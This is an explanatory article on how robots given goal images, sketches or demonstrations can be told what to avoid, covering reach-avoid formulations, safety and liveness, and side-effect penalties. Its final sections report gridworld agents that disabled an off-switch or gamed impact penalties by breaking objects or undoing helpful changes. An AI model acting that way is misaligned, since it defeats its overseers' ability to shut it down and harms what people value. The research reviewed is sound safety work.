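# Expressing prohibitions and keep-out constraints in visual robot goal specifications

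## What a visual goal tells a robot and what a prohibition adds

A visual goal specification is a picture, drawing or recorded demonstration from which a robot works out what task a person wants done. It replaces a written program or spoken command, and part of its appeal is precision. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robotic Visual Instruction* that ordinary language conveys position, direction and distance poorly, and that visual formats do better. These formats all describe something the person wants to happen, but often the person also wants to prevent something along the way. A prohibition is a requirement that some state, contact or outcome never occur while the robot acts.

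Suppose a robot must move a mug from the left side of a table to the right, with a glass vase in between. The person instructing it has to tell it both to move the mug and to leave the vase alone.

Three visual formats are in common use. The first is the goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look when the task is done. It is awkward to produce because somebody has to make it before the robot has done the task. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran their robot arm through a preset motion, placed the object by hand and recorded the view. Image generators can do some of this work. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists SuSIE, which edits the current camera image into an intermediate target, and DALL-E-Bot, which generates the finished arrangement of a scene.

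A sketch is a drawing on top of the robot's camera image. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the tail of an arrow marks where to grasp, its shaft gives waypoints and its head gives the destination. A circle marks an object to pick up or a pivot to turn. The robot follows green strokes first, then blue, then pink. The scheme reduces every task to moving, rotating or picking up, and it has no mark for places the robot must avoid. It works well for specifying actions, and robots succeeded in 87.5% of trials across eight real-world tasks when a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text together) interpreted the drawings.

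In a demonstration, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arm remotely. Engineers then train a policy, a learned rule that turns camera images into actions, to imitate the recorded demonstrations.

### How a robot plans toward a goal image

A sketch or a demonstration comes with a path. A goal image does not, so the robot has to find one. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sets out the procedure plainly. A learned encoder compresses the current camera frame into a latent, a long list of numbers (here 1,408 for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid), and does the same to the goal image. A world model, which is a learned predictor of what the robot will observe after an action, takes a candidate sequence of T actions and predicts the latent at the end of it. The planner scores the sequence by the distance between that prediction and the goal:

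$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert \hat z_T(a_1,\dots,a_T)-z_g\rVert_1$$

Here $z_g$ is the latent of the goal image and $\hat z_T$ is the predicted final latent. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two latents. A low score means that the predicted outcome resembles the goal image.

There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so the planner uses the cross-entropy method. It samples a batch of random sequences, keeps the best few, shifts its sampling toward those, and samples again. After several rounds, the robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the scene again, and replans.

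In *V-JEPA 2*, a robot arm given a single goal image moved to within 4 cm of the target position. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere required two intermediate images as well as the final one. Zholus and colleagues dropped the intermediate images, and their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. Pick-and-place from a single goal image therefore still fails more often than it succeeds, even without an obstacle to avoid.

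The choice of distance measure matters a good deal. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, found that comparing raw pixels works poorly because the arm and its shadow fill so much of the image that the planner matches the arm to its pose in the goal image and neglects smaller objects. Comparing latents eases that problem but still reduces the comparison to a single number. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, average the squared differences between latents over all 256 patches of the image. In their simulated two-room maze, a ball just across the wall from its target scores as close, although it would have to travel round through a doorway. Planning with this score got the ball to its target in 27 of 50 trials, compared with 49 after they adjusted the latents using the planner's own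 earlier runs.

Some planners also score the steps along the way. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the distance to the goal over every predicted step. This rewards getting close early, but the score still measures only distance to the goal.

### A prohibition as a set of states

Control theory has a compact way to write both wishes down. Let $s_t$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$. The goal is a target set $\mathcal T$ of acceptable end states, and the prohibition is a failure set $\mathcal F$ containing every state that counts as a violation. Then

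- the goal requires $s_t\in\mathcal T$ for some $t$;
- the prohibition requires $s_t\notin\mathcal F$ for every $t$.

The mug has to stand on the right side once, at the end. The vase has to be all right at every moment.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, call reaching $\mathcal T$ liveness and avoiding $\mathcal F$ safety, and point out that either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a robot that never moves violates no prohibition but also achieves nothing. The combined problem, "reach-avoid", requires the robot to enter $\mathcal T$ without entering $\mathcal F$ beforehand. The two parts can't be solved separately and then combined, because from some states the robot can do either but not both, as when the arm's only route for delivering the mug to the right side runs through the vase.

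The formula requires avoidance only until the robot reaches the target. An arm that sets the mug down and then sweeps the vase off the table as it withdraws still satisfies the formula, unless the target set also requires the arm to be back at rest. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the requirement never to enter the avoid set also has to be relaxed. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) examines from which starting states a system can reach the target before the avoid set with a probability above a chosen threshold.

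A robot that reacts only when it is about to enter $\mathcal F$ may be unable to avoid it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, simulated a robot lifting a green block from between two red ones, where a red block falling over counted as failure. From step 14 of one run, the red blocks were tipping and no action could stop them from falling, though they did not lie flat until step 28. The robot therefore also needs to stay out of states from which failure is inevitable. A safety filter computes these states, checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a violation.

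### Four kinds of prohibition

Household prohibitions differ in what they put into the failure set, and so in what the robot has to perceive.

A keep-out region is a space that the robot's arm, the object in its gripper, or both must not enter. For instance, a robot carrying a cup of water should stay out of the space above a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and notes that such unsafe states are not necessarily visible. The space above the laptop is empty, and a robot carrying a dry sponge may enter it.

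**An object not to touch.** A robot clearing a table around a freshly iced cake may reach over the cake and pass close beside it as long as nothing touches the icing, so the failure set consists of contacts.

Some prohibitions forbid an outcome, usually spilling, but may allow contact. Nakamura and colleagues let their simulated robot touch, push and tilt two red blocks as long as neither fell. They also gave a real robot arm the task of picking up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. People recognise a spill in a photograph at once, but it is almost impossible to specify in coordinates which states of a soft bag and loose sweets count as a spill.

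Some prohibitions identify something the robot must not change. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an objective that mentions only the box may implicitly express indifference to the vase. The change can be mild, as in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), where a robot may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it.

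To forbid an outcome, a person must name it in advance. A rule against change instead compares the scene with its starting state, so what counts as failure differs for every starting scene, but the person does not have to foresee what could go wrong. This helps because, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* stresses, a robot can do many kinds of harm, such as shorting electrical sockets or damaging walls.

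The boundaries are not sharp. Brunke and colleagues also want the robot to keep the cup upright and move more cautiously near the laptop. These are rules about how the robot moves, but they fit the same definition once the state includes tilt and speed.

### Soft costs and hard constraints

One way a planner can use a failure set is as a soft cost, a finite penalty added to the score of any plan that enters the set. Suppose the direct route, through the vase, scores 4 before any penalty (lower is better) and the detour scores 10. If hitting the vase adds 5, the direct route totals 9 and the planner chooses it. If hitting the vase adds 7, the direct route totals 11 and the planner takes the detour, but it would choose the direct route again if the detour became long enough to score above 11.

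Before the robot compares plans, a hard constraint removes every plan that enters the failure set. The robot therefore won't enter that set to avoid a detour, however long. If every route goes through the vase, no plan remains and the robot stands still. That may be the right result, even though the person who asked for a mug doesn't get one.

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial from numerical rewards, tends toward the soft version because it normally adds up rewards over time, so a later gain can offset an earlier violation. Hsu and colleagues consider such sums unsuited to requirements of this type. They instead take the maximum over time of a function $g(s)$ that is positive inside the failure set, so one violation makes the result positive whatever happens afterwards. *AnySafe* (2025), which uses the opposite sign and therefore a minimum, describes this as a way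 to remember whether the robot ever entered the failure set.

The block-lifting simulation gives some idea of the difference in practice. Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one, tuning the weights for good performance. The policy still toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs. With a safety filter added, it toppled one in 20% of runs and lifted the green block in all the others. The gap is eight runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Another method, which blocks actions above a set level of estimated risk, toppled a red block in 22% of runs at its strictest setting but failed to finish the task in 70%.

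A rate of 20% is also far from "never". The filter applies its rule to a learned failure set inside a learned world model, and if either is wrong, the rule protects the wrong states. The vase can still break under a "hard" constraint, because "hard" describes only how a planner treats the constraint.

### What each format conveys about the vase

"Leave the vase alone" could express any of the four kinds of prohibition. It could mean keeping the mug out of the air above the vase, not touching the vase, not breaking it, or leaving it exactly where it stands. An action can violate some of these rules and not others. Nudging the vase two centimetres violates the rules against touching and against change but breaks nothing, while passing the mug high overhead violates only the rule about the region.

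A goal image of the finished task shows the mug on the right and the vase upright in its old place. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) observes that an encoder takes in the whole scene, whereas a target placement fixes only a few coordinates. A plan that the world model predicts will break the vase should therefore score somewhat worse than one that leaves it standing. This soft penalty is accidental, and nobody chose its size. The image also doesn't show the path to the goal. A robot that carries the mug a centimetre above the vase, or bumps the vase and leaves it rocking back into place, produces the same final image as one that takes a longer route around it. If the person instead clicks on the mug and on its destination, a method that Ebert and colleagues also offer, the goal no longer includes the vase, because their planner can ignore all the other pixels.

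A drawn path gives the robot more information. If a person draws an arrow from the mug, around the vase and to the right, a robot that follows it will probably miss the vase. In the system of Li and colleagues, though, software reduces the arrow to a handful of keypoints and the arm moves to each in turn, so the robot follows the bend only as closely as those points capture it. The arrow specifies the gripper's route but not the elbow's. It also doesn't show why the path bends or how far the robot should stay from the vase. If somebody moves the vase after the arrow is drawn, the path may lead straight into it.

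In a single demonstration that leaves the vase unharmed, the person may have swung wide to avoid it or because the arm was easier to steer that way, and the recording looks the same in both cases. More recordings do not necessarily help. To get a deliberately weak policy, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in which an expert lifted the Skittles bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so nothing could fall out. The resulting policy lifted open bags the same way and often spilled about 85% of the contents.

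## Why images and goal distances leave prohibitions out

Goal images, drawn paths and demonstrations all leave the rule about the vase at least partly unstated, even when used carefully. Pictures have no ordinary way to express "not". A goal image also shows only one moment, while a prohibition applies throughout the task. And once a planner has turned the goal image into a score, harm counts only in proportion to how much it changes the final picture. Engineers would have to solve each of these problems separately. An agreed symbol for "not", for example, would make no difference to a planner that scores only the last step of a plan.

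### Negation in pictures

Sol Worth (1922–1977), a filmmaker and painter who became a scholar of visual communication, summed up the difficulty as "Pictures can't say ain't". The line comes from Worth's *Studying Visual Communication* (2016), a collection edited by Larry Gross and first published in 1981.

A photograph of a bare table shows a table without a vase, but it equally shows a table without a lamp or a cat. Nothing in it marks the vase as the missing object, let alone as one that must be kept away. *When we say no we mean no* (Giora, Heruti and colleagues, 2008) quotes Worth's conclusion that pictures cannot deal with what is not the case. It also quotes John Kennedy's grammatical explanation that pictures have no nouns or verbs, so they cannot express the claim that A is B or that it isn't.

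The obvious counterexample is the road sign with a red bar through an arrow. Worth accepted that the bar means "forbidden" but regarded its use as linguistic rather than pictorial, in effect a word drawn on top of a picture.

Others argue that pictures can express negation. At a meeting described in The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, Leo Groarke gave the example of the crossed-out coat hanger, a pro-choice symbol. Paul van den Hoven, commenting on the talk, asked whether the hanger shows refutation instead. *Can pictures say no or not?* (2014) makes a similar distinction between negation and denial. Roughly, negation describes something as not being so, while denial rejects what another person has said or assumed. The paper analyses a set of advertisements, reports a pilot study of them, and concludes that pictures can say no. However, neither negation nor denial is quite a prohibition. A viewer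 might gather from an advertisement that a snack contains no sugar, but this describes the snack rather than telling the viewer what to do.

Giora and colleagues tested instructions as well as statements. They showed 30 first-year students in Israel 20 pictures with a negation mark, mixed with 12 unmarked ones. The students rated three captions for each picture on a seven-point scale for how well they fit. A crossed-out open door, for example, could mean "Don't leave the door open!" or "Close the door!". Captions that negated the thing in the picture averaged 5.27, compared with 3.80 for captions that named its opposite and 1.77 for loosely related captions. Among commands alone, negated captions averaged 5.69 and opposites 4.10. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the preference, since 11 other raters found the two kinds of caption about equally polite.

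People can therefore read a crossed-out picture as "not this", and they prefer that reading to "the opposite of this". This preference matters when a prohibition is replaced with a goal image of its opposite. A camera can record the opposite of an open door, but "Do not carry the cup over the laptop" has no opposite to record, because every picture with the cup somewhere else fits it equally well.

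However, the students chose among written captions, and they presumably already knew road signs. Giora and colleagues themselves want to see what viewers come up with unprompted. They also call their marks "linguistic-like" because the marks lie over the scene and are not part of it, a point on which they and Worth hardly disagree.

A red slash works because people have learned what it means. A drawing of a vase looks like a vase, but a diagonal line doesn't look like a prohibition, and its meaning depends on the code in use. Among the road signs that Giora and colleagues discuss, a stroke forbids a right turn on one and cancels an earlier sign on another. In their secret signs, American hobos gave a positive meaning to many marks that mean "no" elsewhere, including the cross, so that outsiders couldn't read them. Blissymbolics, an invented picture language, has separate negation marks for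 "the opposite of this" and plain "not this". In a 1997 poster by David Tartakover, three crosses over a picture of Israeli generals both strike the generals out and stand for thirty years of occupation as the Roman numeral XXX.

Someone who draws a red slash over the vase in a goal image therefore cannot count on the robot to treat it as a ban. A planner that compares images treats the slash as a red stripe that the finished scene should contain. The arm cannot paint a stripe, so in a pixel-by-pixel comparison the missing stripe adds about the same amount to every plan's score and doesn't favor plans that avoid the vase. A vision-language model may have learned what the slash means from road signs in its training images. Engineers can also define what a mark means, as Li and colleagues did for arrows and circles. The gap that Worth identified can therefore be closed if the person and the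 robot use the same code. Language already has the word "not", though a robot that receives it may still act as if it weren't there.

### One moment against every moment

Even with an agreed symbol, a picture of one moment would be poorly suited to expressing a requirement that covers every moment. Computer scientists worked out this mismatch for programs long before anyone planned toward goal images. In 1977 Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness, two classes of requirement that Hsu and colleagues apply to robots as avoiding and reaching. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) then gave a formal definition of liveness and presented it alongside one for safety.

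They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, $\sigma=s_0s_1s_2\dots$, and if the program stops, its last state simply repeats. A property $P$ is the set of all runs that satisfy a requirement. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run, $\alpha$ for any finite opening stretch, and $\beta$ for an endless continuation. Then

$$\text{safety:}\quad \sigma\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

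$$\text{liveness:}\quad \forall\alpha\ \exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P$$

Under the safety formula, every run that violates the requirement reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. If the arm hits the vase at step 40, for example, the run has failed regardless of what happens later. The liveness formula describes requirements that can still be met after any number of steps. If the mug is still on the left at step 40, some continuation will move it to its goal.

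The two kinds of requirement also need different evidence. One photograph can confirm that the mug has arrived, but confirming that nothing touched the vase requires a record of the whole run, even though a single frame showing contact would prove a violation. A goal image is one frame, so it suits requirements like the mug's arrival.

A list of goal images cannot express a prohibition either, however long it is. Suppose the robot must match ten images in a fixed order. Whatever it has done so far, some continuation still passes through all ten, so the list is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider note that the only property that is both safety and liveness is the set of all possible runs, which requires nothing. A real prohibition is a safety property that rules out some runs, so no list of goal images is equivalent to one. Intermediate images may still lead the robot along a safer route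 in practice, but they don't restrict its path from one image to the next.

Another of their theorems shows that if there are at least two states, any property, including a prohibition, is the overlap of two liveness properties. This doesn't provide a way to express prohibitions with goal images, because the construction includes the whole original property in both halves ("either the vase stays untouched, or the run ends frozen in state $a$", and the same again with state $b$), which goal images can't do.

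The full request about the mug and the vase combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement "until", in which an event eventually happens and everything before it is of a permitted type. The reach-avoid problem of Hsu and colleagues has the same form. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property, so any instruction can be split this way, and a goal image specifies only the liveness part.

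Applying these definitions to real robots raises two complications. First, robots have deadlines. "Deliver the mug within 200 steps" counts as a safety property under these definitions, because a run that hasn't delivered the mug by step 200 can no longer meet the requirement. A single frame still confirms the delivery, however. Second, the definitions allow any state to follow any other, so a shattered vase could be whole again one step later. Real vases don't mend themselves, so a goal image with an intact vase does exclude runs that shatter it. This indirect protection extends to damage that lasts and that the camera can see. It does not cover brushing against a cake's icing or moving a cup above a laptop, because either may leave no trace.

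### How a goal distance prices damage

Even lasting damage may add very little to a plan's error score. Suppose a planner compares its predicted final picture with the goal image pixel by pixel and adds one point for each pixel that differs. If a mug 5 cm out of place changes 200 pixels and a chip in the rim of the vase changes 6, the chip counts only 3% as much as the misplaced mug.

Now let the number of changed pixels grow in proportion to the distance by which the mug misses its spot. The planner has two options:

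| Plan | Points for the mug | Points for the vase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug exactly in place, vase chipped | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mug 5 mm out of place, vase whole | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The planner picks the plan with the lower score, so it chips the vase. It would do so for any gain in accuracy above 1.5 mm. A person would hardly notice the 5 mm and might be upset about the vase, but the score measures only areas, not how much each change matters. The score also depends on the camera's position, since a chip on the far side of the vase changes no pixels and adds nothing to the score.

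Modern planners compare latents, and an encoder could give small but important things more weight. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested whether encoders do this. In nine simulated arm-manipulation tasks, they positioned the arm and the object independently and computed the distance to the goal image. Moving only the hand by 5 cm increased that distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as moving only the object off target by the margin that separates success from failure. They found the same bias with raw pixels and with several widely used encoders, including V-JEPA 2.

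A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read one quantity out of the latent, located the object cleanly, but the distance gave that information little weight. Bad predictions could not explain the result, because the planner solved 0 of 72 episodes with the usual score even when it used the simulator's exact physics instead of a learned world model. It solved 65 when the score stayed the same but the target was changed to a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration.

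Sakib and colleagues tested the object the robot was supposed to move, not a bystander object, so their ratios don't show how much a latent distance would penalise a chipped vase. Still, if a latent distance undervalues the object the task is about, there is little reason to expect it to give more weight to a neighbour of similar size. The score also becomes less reliable farther from the goal. In their navigation tasks, it picked the better of two neighbouring positions almost every time right beside the goal, but only 50% to 59% of the time six hops away (a hop is about one short block of actions). A small accidental penalty for the vase is unlikely to steer a planner whose main signal is already close to chance.

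### Two routes to the same picture

A goal image captures a prohibition on the path even less well, because nothing in the final picture corresponds to it. Suppose the mug is 40 cm from its destination, with the vase halfway between, and the person wants to keep a 20 cm wide column of air centred on the vase clear. Each action moves the mug 10 cm. The straight route passes over the vase and takes four actions. A detour through a point 20 cm to the side is about 57 cm long and takes six.

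Both routes end with the same picture. The goal-image score depends only on the predicted final latent, so if the predictions are accurate, a planner that looks six actions ahead gives both routes the same score. A planner that looks only four actions ahead will choose the straight, forbidden route, because that route has reached the goal by then and the detour is still 17 cm short.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that looking further ahead can reveal when a detour is worthwhile, but that it also gives the planner many more action sequences to search and lets the world model's errors accumulate.

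Distance to the goal does not measure violations of a prohibition, whichever step of the plan is scored. Sakib and colleagues score a plan by its minimum distance to the target over all steps, so that the robot gets past nearby waypoints smoothly. The minimum suits a goal because one good step is enough. A prohibition depends on the worst step, which is why Hsu and colleagues take a maximum, but taking the maximum of goal distance would still not measure violations.

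The world model can account for some obstacles. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) counts a goal as reached once the latent distance falls below a threshold, and it relies on the learned model to predict no motion into obstacles. That makes sense for a wall, which also stops the robot in the training recordings, but it doesn't keep the arm out of the air above the vase, which the arm can enter without resistance.

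Other recent papers acknowledge this gap. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) observes that safety requirements concern motion and geometry, "not similarity to a goal image", and trains additional models to recover both from the world model's latents. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) improves the goal distance by training it to rise as a path deviates further from the right one. This cut orientation error by a factor of 2.7 against a comparable planner, but the paper lists as a limitation that a cost based purely on closeness to the goal does not model other agents. A better goal distance helps the robot reach its destination more reliably, but does not make it keep clear of a person on the way. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) adds a separately trained constraint checker and illustrates what planners do without one, such as crossing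 a height limit.

### The intact vase in the goal image

The goal image shows the vase upright and whole, which gives the robot some reason to leave it whole. But the image also shows a newspaper at a certain angle and a chair half pushed in, and all three objects look the same as they did before the task. The person cares about the vase, doesn't mind what happens to the newspaper, and may want the chair moved if it is in the way. The robot cannot determine from the goal image which of these objects must stay unchanged.

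A goal image can even make accidental changes part of the goal. Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, trained a real robot arm to push blocks on a table. In one version, a person clicked two points on the camera image and chose a type of push. In the other, the robot received a goal image, which a person had made by performing the task and photographing the result. Across five cluttered settings with ten trials each, the robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with clicks and 19 of 50 with goal images. Bui and colleagues suspect that the person sometimes nudged neighbouring blocks while making the goal image, and that the policy then attended to those shifts and neglected the task.

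The paper did not test this explanation, and its figures support it only in part. Goal images did worse even with a single block on the table, where there were no neighbours to nudge (60% success against 85%). In clutter, the gap widened from 10 to 30 percentage points for pushing two blocks together, but shrank from 35 to 10 for separating one block from a cluster. With so few trials, none of these differences is precise.

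Software that generates goal images can also introduce unwanted changes. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) argues that a policy needs a target "free of spurious changes" more than a polished picture. Its method predicts where the moving objects are and where they will end up, marks both regions, and then generates the goal image from those marks. The image generator can use the marks to distinguish what should change from what should stay. The finished image doesn't include the marks, so a policy that receives only the image has to infer that distinction.

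There seems to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of how often robots that follow goal images damage or displace things outside their task. The study by Bui and colleagues comes closest, but a human judge scored only whether the final arrangement met the task, so disturbances appear only when they spoiled the result. For example, the most common failure in separating blocks, even with clicks, was that the gripper clipped a neighbouring block and pushed both.

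Ordinary success rates don't show what else a robot did while completing its task. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, notes that a policy can disturb a bystander object or force its way past a cabinet door and still get a perfect score. It therefore adds two measures of hazardous contact. *MANIGUARD* (2026) sorts runs by safety as well as success and reports the share that were both safe and successful. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures both the distance between the wrong objects' first and last positions and the length of the path they travelled. If a robot pushes the vase 3 cm aside and later pushes it back, the first measure is zero and the second is 6 cm.

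## Asking the robot to leave things as they are

A goal image shows the vase in its old place but doesn't show that the vase matters more than the newspaper. One remedy is to add a separate goal that the vase stay where it is. This turns "Do not disturb the vase" into a positive instruction, which needs no symbol for "not". Either a person points out the objects that must stay put, or the robot penalizes every change it causes, without anyone pointing them out.

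### Pointing to an object

Ebert and colleagues built the pointing version into their planner. A person tells the robot to move the mug by clicking on the mug and then on its destination. To protect the vase, the person picks the same pixel on the vase as both start and destination.

The planner then has to work out where each clicked point will go under a candidate sequence of actions. It uses a video model that takes the current image and an action and outputs a flow field, which gives the direction and distance that each part of the image moves. Shifting the image accordingly produces the next predicted frame. The planner applies the same shifts to a map of probabilities, which starts with 1 at the clicked pixel and 0 everywhere else. After each step the map shows where the clicked point has probably gone. If $P^{(i)}_t$ is the map for point $i$ after $t$ steps and $g^{(i)}$ is that point's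 destination, the score of a plan is

$$c=\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{d\sim P^{(i)}_t}\lVert d-g^{(i)}\rVert_2$$

The score is the expected distance of each clicked point from its destination, summed over all steps and points. The vase's destination is its starting point, so every predicted step at which it is out of place makes the score worse. The planner therefore penalizes a plan for knocking the vase aside even if the plan later pushes it back, which it would not do if it compared only the last frame with a goal image.

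The score is still a soft penalty, so the planner will move the vase if that lowers the total. Suppose the mug starts 12 pixels from its destination and the planner looks three steps ahead. Pushing straight through leaves the mug 8, 4 and 0 pixels away and the vase 0, 2 and 2 pixels out of place, for a total of 16. Going around leaves the mug 10, 7 and 3 pixels away and the vase untouched, for a total of 20, so the planner pushes straight through. Ebert and colleagues describe weights for the clicked points, but these reflect how reliably the robot can track each point, not how much the object matters.

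A test of keep-still clicks compared two video models on a robot arm that had to push one object around another, such as a stuffed toy around a power drill. In this task the gripper often passes between the camera and the obstacle. The older model builds each predicted frame only from the frame before it, so once the gripper covers the obstacle, the model loses the obstacle's pixels and predicts that the clicked point moves away with the arm. A harmless plan then looks like one that drags the obstacle along, and the planner usually found no solution. The newer model can also copy pixels from the first frame, so the obstacle reappears in the prediction once the arm has passed.

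The results cover eight combinations of objects and goals, in pixels of a 64×64 image, with standard errors:

| Video model | Target moved closer by | Obstacle displaced by |
|---|---|---|
| Newer, handles occlusion | 10.6 ± 0.82 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| Older | 0.83 ± 0.25 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |

The older model disturbed the obstacle less, but this doesn't count in its favor because the robot barely did the task. For each pixel of progress, the robot moved the obstacle about 1.3 pixels, compared with 0.14 with the newer model.

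The experiment doesn't show how much the keep-still click helped, because Ebert and colleagues report no results for pushes made without it. A person marked the final positions, and because a displacement can't be less than zero, marking errors tend to inflate small displacements. In another of their experiments, 15 pixels corresponded to about 7.5 cm. If the same scale applies here, the obstacle moved about 7 mm, which hardly matters for a power drill but might for a vase at the edge of a shelf.

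A click also protects only one point, so a vase can turn or tilt around that point without adding much to the score. Somebody has to click on every object worth protecting. The robot must also be able to see all target objects throughout, which Ebert and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Penalising change without marking anything

A general penalty on change removes the need to click. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as an amount that they subtract from the task reward at every step:

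$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the robot can no longer reach:

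$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

A simple example is a world with four states, in which the mug is on the left or the right and the vase is whole or broken. From any state with a whole vase, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Moving the mug, which is the robot's job, adds no penalty because the robot can move it back. The robot is penalized for breaking the vase even though nobody has told it that vases matter.

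With several vases, each break adds less to the penalty than the one before, because it halves the number of states still within reach. The first break adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the tenth about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken several vases has little reason to spare the next. This version also ignores any change the robot could undo, so it would let the robot push a vase across the table. Another version, in which $R$ falls with the number of steps needed to reach a state, penalizes that too.

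The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Using the starting scene as the baseline causes trouble when the world changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. Eating sushi is irreversible, so the agent (the program that stands in for a robot) took the dish off the belt to prevent it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that was penalized for any departure from the starting scene, which included a moving toy train. The agent broke the train because a broken train stays in one place.

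Krakovna and colleagues also tried comparing the scene with what it would look like if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but creates another. In one test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

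Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step, then follows both outcomes forward in time to catch delayed effects. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. But doing nothing can itself cause harm. In their example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A robot arm holding a full cup would have a similar problem if "doing nothing" meant cutting power to its motors.

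Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all of these faults, but only in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ separately for each world, using a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, which a household robot would not have. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical in more complex worlds because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other. There are far too many possible camera images to do this for a robot that treats each image as a state.

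### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid comparing all pairs of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could still expect to collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

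$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the auxiliary goals don't have to include "keep the vase whole". Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in a gridworld where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, five were enough to prevent it.

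The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch when somebody is about to use it, because disabling the switch leaves the robot able to achieve more than it could if it were off. In a gridworld with an off-switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled it. The full method, with a perfect model of the world, passed that test and four others, but a version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

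The penalty can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent can attain nothing after that, so every $Q_i(s,a)$ is 0 and the fraction equals 1. Finishing therefore earns a total of $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the agent never finishes. A different way of ending runs would avoid this result, but the same tendency appeared in a larger test.

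That test used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. *SafeLife 1.0 (2019)* introduced the game and concluded that penalties of this type needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried such a penalty with a single auxiliary goal. They trained an encoder to compress what the agent sees into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects, measured as damage to green cells that the task reward ignored. When $\lambda$ was large, the agent stopped moving.

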